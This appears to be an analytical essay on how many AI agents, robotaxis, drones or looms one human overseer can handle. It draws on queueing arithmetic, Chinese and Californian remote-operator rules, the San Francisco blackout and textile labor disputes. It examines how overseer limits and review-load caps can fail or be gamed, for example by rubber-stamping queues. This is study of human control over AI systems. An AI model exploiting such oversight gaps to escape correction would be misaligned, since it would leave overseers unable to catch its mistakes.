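As with the insurer's errors, even a weak correlation between machines makes the number needing attention vary much more. Each machine has roughly a 5 percent chance of needing attention at any moment. If the machines are independent, an average of 45 need attention, with a standard deviation of 6.5. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two machines raises the standard deviation to 21. A firm with 60 overseers has 15 more than it needs on average, which covers more than two standard deviations if the machines are independent but less than one with that correlation.

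The firm could reduce the backlog by grouping identical requests so that one answer settles them all. An overseer who took an hour to diagnose the shared problem would still finish eight hours sooner than the 50 overseers answering requests one by one. However, a wrong answer would then go to all 900 machines.

### The insurer's reviewers

The invented insurer's 25 reviewers each work 150 hours a month. If a large claim takes 30 minutes, a reviewer's 200 large claims take 100 hours. The other 50 hours have to cover 3,800 small claims that AI has decided, which leaves

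50 × 3,600 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 47 seconds

for each one, with no time for anything else. That may be enough to compare a windshield photo with a $400 bill, but probably not to find out why a ceiling is damp.

If a proper check takes five minutes, checking every small claim would take each reviewer 317 hours a month. Adding the large claims would bring utilization to 278 percent, and the insurer would need 70 reviewers instead of 25. Its present staff could each check at most 600 small claims a month, or 16 percent of them. Keeping utilization to 70 percent would leave each reviewer time for only 60 checks, fewer than one small claim in 60.

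A cap on the number of agents wouldn't protect the time reviewers have for each claim. If the same 500 agents settled twice as many small claims, reviewers would have 24 seconds for each one. In a week when a hailstorm brought 50,000 extra small claims, they would have about 15 seconds.

### Limits on review load

Another option is to cap the work that reaches each reviewer instead of the number of machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends that organizations using AI agents set a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

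All of these responses reduce utilization. Slowing the agents lowers *r*, the number of requests each one makes in an hour. Pausing some of them lowers *N*, and adding reviewers raises *c*. If nothing else changes, overloaded reviewers will probably lower the remaining term, *s*, by spending less time on each request. They can clear any queue by approving everything in it, so a short queue is weak evidence that they are coping.

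Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones. The insurer could sort its small claims this way. Suppose AI refuses 2 percent of small claims, and reviewers spend five minutes on each refusal but don't look at approvals. Each reviewer then has 76 refusals a month, which take a little over six hours. With the large claims included, utilization is 71 percent.

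A limit on this load could catch some failures that an agent cap would miss. If a faulty update made the model refuse every hail claim, refusals would rise from 1,900 a month to about 20,500, and utilization would reach 112 percent. The insurer would have to pause its agents or find more reviewers, and either step would lead someone to look for the source of the refusals.

But the limit works only for problems that create more work for reviewers. If the update made the model approve every claim, including fraudulent ones, reviewers would have no refusals to check and their workload would fall. The insurer could also stay under the limit by classing more of its claims as low-risk, much as banks lowered their own risk weights.

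Reid and colleagues don't give a figure for the maximum load, which would depend on the work, but they suggest a way to test whether a load is too high. Reviewers first establish the right answers for a set of past cases, with plenty of time to judge them. The organization then slips known mistakes into the normal flow of work and measures how many its reviewers catch. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted mistakes when they have five minutes for each claim, but only 40 when they have 47 seconds. The insurer should use five minutes as *s* when it calculates utilization, even if its reviewers usually finish in less than a minute.

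## Remote operator ratios for robotaxis and drones

Robotaxi companies are a working example of overseer ratios because they already pay people to assist fleets of vehicles remotely. China's transport ministry has published a maximum number of driverless taxis per remote operator. California drafted a rule requiring companies to state their own maximum, but left that requirement out of the rules it adopted.

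### Driving, assisting and monitoring

The number of vehicles a person can handle depends on the job. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle in a situation it can't manage, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. Companies may also have staff who monitor vehicles for trouble that the vehicles haven't reported.

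| Job | What the person does | What limits the number of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Controls a vehicle in real time | A person can safely drive only one at a time |
| Remote assistance | Answers vehicles' requests for help | How often vehicles ask, and how long each answer takes |
| Monitoring | Watches vehicles for trouble | How many a person can follow attentively |

One person could reasonably handle forty vehicles if the job is to answer an occasional question, but not if the company relies on that person to notice a car drifting toward a cyclist.

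Some staff do more than one of these jobs. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). While driving one car, they can't help any others.

The invented insurer's ratio of 20 agents per reviewer also doesn't show what kind of work the reviewers do. Reviewers who settle large claims themselves are doing something like remote driving. They would be assisting if they answered agents' questions, and monitoring if they checked finished claims for mistakes.

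### China's limit of three taxis per person

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in December 2023, let a company run fully autonomous taxis with no staff on board if the city government approves, the taxis stay in designated areas, and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Safety officers must know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

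The guidelines don't explain why the limit is three. A low number makes sense for people who may have to take control, since an officer who spends five minutes on one taxi leaves the other two unsupervised. The same limit would be very cautious for people who only give advice.

The limit also doesn't cover vehicles that need a driver or safety officer on board. These include buses, in principle trucks, and taxis that are only "highly" autonomous. In the usual classification, a highly autonomous vehicle can drive itself only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, while a fully autonomous one can drive anywhere. On a strict reading, most of today's robotaxis would need a safety officer in the car.

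The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had found no final version by October 2025. By then some companies were planning for much higher ratios. Pony.ai, a large Chinese operator, said in 2025 that it was working toward 30 vehicles per remote assistant, ten times the ministry's figure. It could meet both numbers by also employing safety officers, but that would cancel most of the savings, so it presumably didn't expect the trial limit to constrain it for long.

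The guidelines also require vehicles to record their operating data, including any remote commands they receive, and to send the key data to local authorities in real time. This less noticed requirement may be more useful to a regulator, because an authority that collected the commands could work out how often people step in.

### Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, says it has about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. At the Chinese ratio of three vehicles per person, the same fleet would need 1,000 people.

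The figure doesn't show how many of the vehicles are on the road. If a third of them were parked or charging, the ratio would be about 29 moving vehicles per assistant. The figure also excludes other staff, such as people who talk to passengers or collect stranded cars.

The most important omission is how often the vehicles request help. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, an assistant with 43 vehicles is busy 36 percent of the time when each vehicle sends one request an hour, and 72 percent when each sends two. At three requests per vehicle an hour, the assistant can't keep up.

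An inspector who knew only the ratios could worry about the wrong company, because a company with far fewer vehicles per assistant could have more overloaded assistants. If an assistant has three vehicles, each vehicle asks for help ten times an hour, and each request takes three minutes, the assistant gets 90 minutes of work every hour.

### What seven companies refused to disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, including how often their remote assistants intervene. All seven companies refused to disclose that figure.

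Markey's report treats the refusals mainly as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than their makers suggest. Because of the refusals, outsiders also cannot calculate how busy the assistants are or judge whether a ratio such as Waymo's is safe.

An average rate of requests would be somewhat useful, but it could mislead because some requests take much longer than others. Confirming that a car may cross a junction takes an assistant a few seconds, while helping one stuck behind a fallen tree may take several minutes. Publishing a single rate would also reward companies for making their cars request help less readily. A regulator would learn more from the number of requests of each type, the time assistants spent on them and how long the cars waited, both on average and during the busiest hours.

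The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Reported averages ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, but Tesla and Aurora gave none. Waymo, half of whose assistants are overseas, reported 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas. The report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

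For remote assistance, latency is probably a smaller problem than waiting for a free assistant. A one-minute wait in a queue delays a car 240 times as long as a latency of 250 milliseconds. But latency may also lead an assistant to give bad advice based on an outdated picture, however short the queue is.

All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant may have been rushed, unfamiliar with American traffic law or looking at old images. Assigning fewer cars to each assistant would help only with the rushing.

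Senator Edward J. Markey is preparing a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office's description of the bill doesn't include a maximum number of vehicles per assistant.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo then suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park.

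The requests came in a rush, which may have been more of a problem than their total number. If each of the 7,000 successful crossings had taken a minute of an assistant's time, 70 assistants with nothing else to do could have handled them all in 100 minutes, and Waymo describes the requests as only occasional. However, cars stuck in heavy traffic may have needed much more than a minute each, and the number of successful crossings doesn't show how many cars got stuck.

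In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility, which he labels as speculation. He writes that companies in this industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, which can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so assistants needed to free them in the right order. A system that treats each car as a separate request can't easily do that.

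Smith also asks what a car does while it waits. A car that pulls over can wait ten minutes without much harm, but one that stops in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it. Rules about where cars may wait could help as much as rules about staffing.

To fix this, Waymo is changing its software to give the cars more information about power failures, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, which could shorten queues with the same fleet and staff, but people will also check fewer of the crossings. The effect on safety depends on how often the assistants were catching mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

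### The Wuhan outage

On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

The San Francisco cars were working but needed responses from remote staff, whereas the Wuhan cars had failed, so more remote staff probably would not have helped there. If Baidu had one safety officer for every three taxis, as the trial guidelines require, each officer would have had about three stalled cars. At ten minutes per car, they would have finished in half an hour. The two-hour waits suggest that Baidu either had far fewer officers or couldn't restart the cars remotely.

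When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car, so the number of vehicles per field worker matters more than the number per remote assistant. The Chinese guidelines don't limit the number per field worker. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for them.

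A few weeks after the Wuhan failure, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter more cities. So for a while, China limited fleet sizes instead of relying on the remote operator ratio.

The effect on growth is less clear. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in late May that Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of driverless cars that year and kept their expansion targets. Some of those cars may have gone into service before the suspension or under permits the companies already held.

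### Why California dropped the maximum

California's DMV published an informal draft of its new rules, *Article 3.7 Express Terms*, in August 2024. The draft would have required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report the maximum number of vehicles they would assign to each remote driver or assistant at once. Companies would also have had to submit fatigue assessment results, explain how they had chosen the limit and describe how they would prevent errors caused by working beyond it.

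This rule was weaker than China's because each company would have chosen its own number. But the company would have had to defend that number, and after an accident an inspector could have compared it with the actual workload. Lockridge (2024), in *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*, described the number as how many vehicles each worker could safely monitor.

Carmakers objected to much of the draft. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), opposed the wider demands for data, including staffing data, and a requirement that remote staff work in California. It argued that companies could not expand nationally if every state had such a requirement. In its overview of concerns, it did not single out the maximum number of vehicles.

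The California DMV dropped the maximum in its formal proposal of April 2025. Companies would instead describe how they assign requests for assistance and decide the number of assistants they need at a given time. The final rules kept this approach. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the description would help the department review incidents and learn how many assistants safe operation requires. It adds that the requirements for assistants follow the industry's own best practices.

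Those are reasons to ask about staffing, but they don't show what was wrong with asking for a maximum as well. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* may offer a clue in its explanation of why the department dropped a plan to issue a permit to each remote assistant. Commenters had pointed out that assistants don't drive. The department accepted that they only offer guidance while the vehicle stays in control, and added that individual permits would be a burden because assistants may change jobs often. If assistants only advise, the number of vehicles per assistant may seem less important for safety. But the DMV made this argument about permits, so it is only a guess that the same thinking led to the change to the maximum.

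The new wording has one clear advantage over a fixed maximum, because the number of assistants a company needs "at a given time" can rise during a storm or a blackout. A company could have reported a limit of 43 vehicles per assistant, kept to it throughout the San Francisco blackout and still had a backlog.

But describing a process doesn't commit a company to having enough staff. San Francisco's transportation agency complained in June 2025 that the proposal contained no staff-to-vehicle ratios and nothing to stop one remote driver from operating several vehicles at once (SFMTA, 2025). The complaint is most convincing for remote driving. A limit of one vehicle per remote driver at a time would be easy to justify and enforce, and the DMV could have adopted it without setting a ratio for remote assistants.

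### Thirty seconds to answer

Under a California law passed in 2024, companies that apply to test driverless cars have had to certify since July 1, 2026 that they have a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Someone who understands the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Police officers or firefighters near the car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice link.

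Unlike a fixed ratio, a response-time standard makes the number of staff a company needs depend on how many calls it receives. Companies whose cars cause more trouble will receive more calls and need more people to answer them. If better software reduces the calls, the company can cut its staff without asking the regulator to change the rule.

The standard's weak point is verification, because companies only have to certify that they meet it. In a letter of December 18, SFMTA (2025) asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer.

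These bands would reveal more than an average. Suppose that in one month a company answers 990 calls in five seconds each, but ten calls wait 20 minutes during a blackout, the month's only emergency. The average wait is 17 seconds, well within the limit, despite the company's failure during the blackout.

The standard also covers only calls from emergency officials. SFMTA warned that no time limit applied to answering a vehicle's own request for help, so a car might wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes without the company having to report it as immobilized. Two days later, the blackout produced a backlog of these requests.

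There is also no deadline for sending someone to a stranded car. According to SFMTA, emergency workers in San Francisco have waited up to 90 minutes for companies' field staff, including when several vehicles were in the way. An assistant who answered the phone in five seconds could comply with the rule even if the car kept blocking a fire engine.

A time limit for answering vehicles' own requests would fill the largest gap. The regulator could, for example, require companies to answer 95 percent of requests within a minute, measured separately for each hour so that fast answers on quiet nights couldn't offset slow ones in the afternoon. Companies might respond by programming cars to ask less often, as they might if they had to publish their request rates, so the regulator would also need to track crashes and cars stopped in traffic.

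### Drones

Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) main rule for small commercial drones, limits each pilot to flying one aircraft at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, and companies that stage drone light shows use such waivers to let one pilot fly hundreds of drones.

A light show needs little supervision per drone because each drone follows a programmed path over a closed area. The pilot's main task is to stop the show if something goes wrong. The FAA can use a waiver to approve a high ratio of drones to pilots for one kind of flight without allowing it for others. But someone has to examine each application, which becomes impractical if thousands of companies want to fly deliveries every day.

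The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case approval for many flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Companies could get a permit fairly easily, but it would limit them to 100 active aircraft for package delivery and 25 for farming, aerial surveying and public-interest work. Companies that wanted larger fleets could apply for a certificate, which would involve closer FAA oversight.

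These limits apply to the company, regardless of staff size. A delivery company with 100 drones would have 20 drones per person if five people supervised them and 100 per person if one did. Hiring more people would not allow the company to operate more drones, whereas it would under an overseer ratio.

A fleet limit gives some protection against failures like the one in Wuhan. If faulty software grounded every drone a permit holder was flying, at most 100 would come down, however few people were watching. The protection would be weaker if many permit holders used the same software, because one fault could ground all their fleets at once.

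The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, and by law had until December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule. The White House had been reviewing the rule since July 10 and had not finished by December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). When the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, it asked how aircraft should signal their positions and when crewed aircraft should give way to drones, but did not ask about the fleet limits.

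## Machines-per-worker limits in labor history

From the 1840s to the 1930s, textile workers and mill owners in several countries fought over how many looms one weaver should tend. Their limits were much like overseer ratios, and the records show how well such limits lasted as machines, materials and wages changed.

### A weaver's work at each loom

A loom raises and lowers a set of long threads, the warp, while a shuttle carries another thread, the weft, back and forth between them. Each crossing is called a pick. A power loom runs by itself until the bobbin in the shuttle runs out of thread or something breaks.

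Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, collected the times for these interruptions from old manuals and tests on museum looms. The table applies these times to a loom running at 130 picks a minute, a typical speed for the mid-nineteenth century.

| Task | How often | Weaver's time | Minutes per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the shuttle and refill the spare | Every 7 minutes | 21 seconds | 2.8 |
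| Mend a broken weft thread | Every 28 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.4 |
| Mend a broken warp thread | Every 46 minutes | 60 seconds | 1.3 |

These tasks took about 4.6 minutes per loom each hour, so a weaver could in theory run 13 looms. The real number was lower because of rarer jobs, such as fitting a new warp, and because threads broke at random. While the weaver mended a thread on one loom, others could stop and sit idle, as robots do when their operator is busy.

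The Northrop automatic loom, which American mills began using in 1895, replaced empty bobbins itself. Without that task, the first in the table, each loom needs only 1.7 minutes of attention per hour, so a weaver could run 2.6 times as many. *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017), a long essay on economic history, reports a similar increase, with American weavers averaging 8 ordinary looms or 18 automatic ones. A limit of eight looms, suited to the older machines, would have left a weaver with automatic looms idle for much of the day.

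Yarn strength also affected how many looms a weaver could manage. If weaker yarn doubled the number of breaks, an ordinary loom would need 6.3 minutes of attention per hour instead of 4.6, and a weaver could manage about a quarter fewer. An automatic loom would need twice as much attention, because breaks are the only work the table still lists for it, so the manageable number would halve. English mills had this problem with their soft warp yarn, which suited automatic looms less well than the stronger American yarn, according to Chest of Books' *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery Continued*.

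### Better machines or better weavers?

In 1842, during a depression, the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, moved their weavers from two looms to three. Bessen traced the change through the payroll records of one weaving room with 144 looms. The weavers could not keep up at first, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. After about a year and a half, the looms were back to their old speed and nearly back to their old output. By 1855 the average weaver in that room ran 3.4 looms, up from 1.8 in 1835, although the looms had hardly changed.

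The mill also cut the piece rate, the payment for a given length of cloth, by 28 percent. Once output per loom had recovered, a weaver with three looms produced 50 percent more cloth than before and earned about 8 percent more.

Some historians have treated this as exploitation, with weavers producing more because they worked harder. Bessen accepts that they may have, but argues that they first had to learn to run three looms. If effort alone explained the gain, output per weaver should have peaked in the summer of 1842, before the pay cuts, but it showed no clear rise until early 1844. New weavers also took longer to reach full speed on three or four looms than earlier recruits had taken on two, presumably because they had to learn to spot trouble early and plan their rounds.

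Over the whole century, the number of looms per American weaver rose about sevenfold. Bessen estimates that inventions account for only a doubling, and that rising wages, which encouraged mills to save on labor, added about 12 percent. He attributes the remaining factor of about three mainly to learning on the job. Inventions contributed more to output per hour, accounting for half to two-thirds of the growth that came from technical change, with learning accounting for the rest.

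The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), describes better workers as ones who spent less time monitoring the looms. Pseudoerasmus cites figures showing that a weaver with one loom in the early nineteenth century spent 70 to 75 percent of the time just watching it, while a weaver with eight looms in 1900 spent about 20 percent watching and the rest working. Pseudoerasmus takes this as evidence that the work became more intense, whereas Bessen stresses skill. The accounts are compatible, since a skilled weaver who is busy 80 percent of the time is still working harder than one who is busy 30 percent.

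The Lowell figures show that a short trial can mislead anyone setting a ratio. A test in the summer of 1842 would have shown that three looms per worker were too many, but two years later it would have shown that workers could manage them.

### Looms per weaver around the world

By 1910, mills around the world used similar machines, many from the same British makers, but with very different numbers of workers per machine. Clark (1987) assembled the figures in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* Spindles are the parts of a spinning machine that twist and wind the yarn.

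| Country or region | Weekly wage | Ordinary looms per weaver | Ring spindles per spinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 8.0 | 902 |
| Southern United States | $6.50 | 6.0 | 770 |
| Britain | $5.00 | 3.8 | 625 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 2.9 | 327 |
| Mexico | $2.60 | 2.5 | 540 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 1.6 | 190 |
| India | $0.78 | 1.9 | 214 |
| China | $0.54 | 1.5 | 168 |

Low wages would justify a mill hiring more workers per machine only if the extra workers saved something else, for example by getting more cloth out of each loom. Clark found no sign that they did so in 1910. Even if Chinese machines had produced 15 percent more per hour than British ones, this would have justified only about 14.5 percent of China's extra workers.

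Poor cotton doesn't explain why workers in low-wage countries tended fewer machines. It makes yarn break more often, but mills in those countries also used far more people than British or American mills for doffing, the removal of full spools, which has nothing to do with breaks. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because the industry in the American South grew almost as fast as China's and hired farm families who had never seen a factory, yet its workers tended more than five times as many machines. The workers were also capable of running more machines. Poles, Italians, Greeks and Portuguese made up over a quarter of the workforce in northern American mills, where they ran several times as many machines as their compatriots at home.

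Clark concluded that something in the local environment or culture determined how much work people did, though he could not say what. In some places workers refused to tend more machines. He quotes a visitor to a Bombay mill in the 1920s who watched two spinning machines for three minutes without seeing a thread break. The workers told the visitor that taking on more machines would be unfair when so many men needed jobs.

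Pseudoerasmus accepts much of Clark's evidence but thinks the difference came from bargaining power. By the early 1930s, Japanese mills had reached about 6 looms per weaver and 600 spindles per spinner, while India was still at 2 and 200. Japanese employers had broken strikes and unions with the state's help. Indian workers could still strike, and an attempt to assign them more machines had led to the great Bombay strike of 1928. Clark had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that disputes arose at levels that matched local wages, over a second loom in India, a fourth in France and a sixth in Britain, so the strength of unions couldn't be the key. His reply is weaker against the later figures, because the number of machines per worker in Japan roughly tripled in about twenty years.

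Bessen objects that Clark tested for years of experience, but someone who has spent ten years running two looms has never had the chance to learn to run six. He argues that employers have to assign the extra looms, and accept lower output for a while, before anyone can acquire the skill.

When Indian mills bought automatic looms, weavers in Madras would accept only four to six each, while Japanese weavers ran 20 to 25. Learning is a less convincing explanation here, because by the timings in the table of tasks, four automatic looms need about 7 minutes of attention per hour, less than the 9 minutes that two ordinary looms need. So the weavers were protecting jobs or holding out for more pay, and the mills could not recover the high cost of the new looms. In Mexico, unions with government backing won a contract during the revolution that fixed the number of machines per worker, which is the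 closest of these cases to a legal cap.

### The more looms dispute in Lancashire

Weavers in Lancashire, the center of the British cotton industry, traditionally ran four looms. In 1928 a few mills in Burnley began trying eight looms per weaver and gave the weavers help with other duties. Exports were collapsing, and employers wanted to extend the system across the county to cut costs.

The trials showed that eight looms per weaver were generally workable, according to Cottontown's *Crisis in the Industry*, a local history of nearby Blackburn. The two sides disagreed about pay and jobs. Moving each weaver from four looms to six meant that the same looms needed a third fewer weavers, and unemployment in Blackburn had already reached 52 percent in June 1930. During the nineteenth century, by contrast, power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but factory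 weaving jobs increased because cheaper cloth sold so much better, according to an IMF article (2015). In Lancashire in 1930, sales would have had to rise by half to keep every weaver employed on six looms, and they were falling.

Early in 1931 the employers locked the weavers out to force the issue. Union members voted against letting their leaders negotiate, and the lockout cost the county £2 million a week in lost orders and wages, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Lancashire Weavers* (1931). The employers gave up after four weeks.

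The union had won, but it couldn't stop mill owners from offering their own terms, and many weavers accepted them. One Blackburn official reported that weavers thought more looms were better than unemployment pay. By the summer of 1932, more than 40 Blackburn mills were paying less than the county's agreed price list, mostly by cutting wages without changing the number of looms. In late August, over 150,000 workers went on strike for four weeks. According to North West Labour History's *The Calling of the 1932 Cotton Strike*, they failed to keep their existing wages but regained a county agreement.

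The resulting Midland Agreement made six looms the main system. Weavers would earn about 20 percent more for running 50 percent more looms, so their pay per loom would fall by about a fifth. Union delegates ratified the agreement in December by 104 votes to 40, according to The Spectator's *More Looms to a Weaver* (1932).

Some mills then got around it by keeping their weavers on four looms but paying them the new six-loom rates. If output per loom stayed the same, those weavers lost a fifth of their pay, which a limit of four looms per weaver would not have prevented.

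Both sides eventually asked the government for help. In May 1934 the Minister of Labour introduced a bill to give agreed wage rates the force of law (Hansard, 1934). The Spectator's *The Government and Cotton* (1934) explains that private agreements had failed because individual manufacturers broke away from them with the consent of their own workers. Workers are well placed to report a breach, but those who fear losing their jobs may go along with it.

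The six-loom standard was also short-lived. Between 1948 and 1950, when cloth was selling well and weavers were scarce, Lancashire mills installed many automatic looms, and one weaver could run 20 to 25 of them.

### The American stretch-out

American textile workers called the same practice the stretch-out. Mills in the South adopted it to save money after the industry slumped in 1929, and some also banned restroom trips and other breaks, according to Murray's *Textile Strike of 1934*.

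Employers could also raise the load by running the same machines faster. *A Million Workers Say Strike* (Reeve, 1934), an article in the Communist-aligned magazine *New Masses*, quotes a textile worker whose mill had gone from 136 picks a minute to 144, about 6 percent faster. Weavers' pay there for a 40-hour week had fallen from $27.95 to $21 over two years. A cap on looms would not have prevented either change.

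Reducing the machine load was a central demand when textile workers across the country went on strike in September 1934. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a board under John Winant, the governor of New Hampshire, to look into their complaints. The board found that no general formula for regulating the stretch-out was feasible yet, according to Time's *Labor Claims Credit*. It proposed that an impartial board of three examine individual mills instead. After the board reported, the strikers' leader, Francis Gorman, called off the strike and claimed to have ended the stretch-out. Waldman (1934), in *The Textile Strike Sell Out*, also in *New Masses*, complained that one board had handed the problem to a second, which would appoint a third.

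The rule that followed limited the effort required of workers instead of fixing a number of looms. In October, Roosevelt ordered cotton mills not to increase that effort while a work assignment board studied the question. A mill could not give a worker more machines as long as the raw material, yarn, cloth and equipment stayed the same. If any of these changed, the number of machines could go up or down, provided the job took no more effort than before.

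This dealt with the main weakness of a fixed ratio. If a mill bought yarn that broke half as often, then by the timings in the table an ordinary loom would need 3.7 minutes of attention per hour instead of 4.6, and a weaver could tend ten looms instead of eight without working harder. But someone had to measure the effort for each combination of yarn, cloth and loom. An inspector could count a mill's looms in an hour, but timing every kind of stoppage might take weeks.

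The board had little time to develop such a method. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the industry codes, which had given the government authority over working conditions in the mills. Mill owners had meanwhile fired and blacklisted strike leaders, and the stretch-out continued uninterrupted, according to Macmillan's *The American Promise*.

### Selling the limits on the docks

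The West Coast longshore workers' union had rules that capped most sling loads (the cargo a crane lifts at one time) at 2,100 pounds, set minimum sizes for work gangs, and required dockworkers to handle some cargo twice. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union accepted payment in return for giving employers much more freedom to change these practices and bring in machines.

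In return, the employers agreed to pay $29 million over about five and a half years. Part of the money paid for retirement benefits, including $7,920 for a man who retired at 65 after 25 years of service. Another part guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the available work. Employers could not use the changes as grounds for laying off fully registered longshoremen, but casual and partially registered workers did not get the same protection.

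Productivity rose by roughly 40 percent in the first five years. Much of the early gain came from heavier loads and smaller gangs rather than new equipment, so some men who had sold the limits were now lifting more. Cargo volumes also grew, which kept registered men in work through the mid-1960s. Shipping containers later eliminated most of the old loading work, and jobs declined as men retired and employers hired fewer replacements.

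Unlike the loom limits, the sale gave workers a share in the gains from new methods, so they had less reason to block them. But the price was a fixed sum, agreed before anyone knew how much labor containers would save.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have kept more of their restrictions. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union won a pay rise of about 62 percent over six years, and in January 2025 it settled the remaining dispute over automation. The contract still bars fully automated equipment but lets ports introduce some semi-automated machinery. According to news reports, it guarantees union jobs when ports add such technology, including certain cranes. In a joint announcement, the two sides promised to protect existing jobs and create more, but they gave no number of workers per crane, so the announcement doesn't show that the contract sets a fixed ratio.

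Even a strict rule requiring one new worker for each new crane would guarantee a wage without specifying the worker's duties. The port could comply by hiring someone to stand nearby.

### Who could count and who could refuse

Loom limits were much easier to check than a cap on AI agents. Everyone in a weaving shed could see how many looms each weaver ran, so no inspector had to ask the owner for records. The hypothetical insurer's 25 reviewers can't see its 500 agents, and if the company started another 200, they might notice only that more cases were arriving.

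To enforce a limit, workers needed the power to withhold labor as well as the ability to count. Bombay's workers could refuse extra machines because they could stop the mills. Blackburn's weavers knew exactly which mills had broken the agreement, but so many people were out of work that owners could replace them. On the West Coast docks, the union helped run the hiring halls that sent men to each job, so it knew the size of the gangs and could withhold labor if an employer broke the rules. Employers were willing to pay for the limits instead of ignoring them because the union had this power.

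These limits protected workers' jobs, pay and stamina. They were never meant to keep people in control of the machines, as limits on robotaxis per remote operator usually are. A weaver with four looms had no more say than one with eight over what the mill wove, how fast the looms ran or whether the owner replaced them. Nor did anyone fear that a loom would do something on a large scale that its owner had not intended. When a shuttle ran empty or a thread broke, the worst result was usually some spoiled cloth, which the weaver could see.

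## Whether the numbers track human control

The ratio of agents to people doesn't measure how many of the agents' mistakes an overseer catches. A person overseeing 20 AI agents may catch most of them or almost none. The overseer may have the power to stop the agents, as a weaver could stop the loom on seeing a flaw in the cloth, but never use it because the mistakes are hard to spot among thousands of correct decisions.

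### A test of control

A person controls what an AI system does if the outcome would change when the AI's output was wrong, or when the person wanted something else. The first is the ability to correct the AI and the second is the ability to steer it. A reviewer who spots every wrongful refusal but has no say over the settlement policy can only correct the AI, while a claims director who can rewrite the policy but never opens a claim can only steer it. Belonging to a group with the formal power to change an outcome is not enough for control, because its members may never notice a reason to use that power.

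Correcting a mistake takes several steps:

chance of correcting a mistake = chance of looking at the case × chance of noticing the mistake × chance of acting in time.

An overseer who looks at 90 percent of cases, notices half of the mistakes in them and acts in time on 80 percent of those will correct 36 percent of all mistakes. An overseer ratio mainly affects how many cases the overseer looks at and how many mistakes they notice, because it limits the time available for each case. It measures the opportunity for control rather than control itself. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

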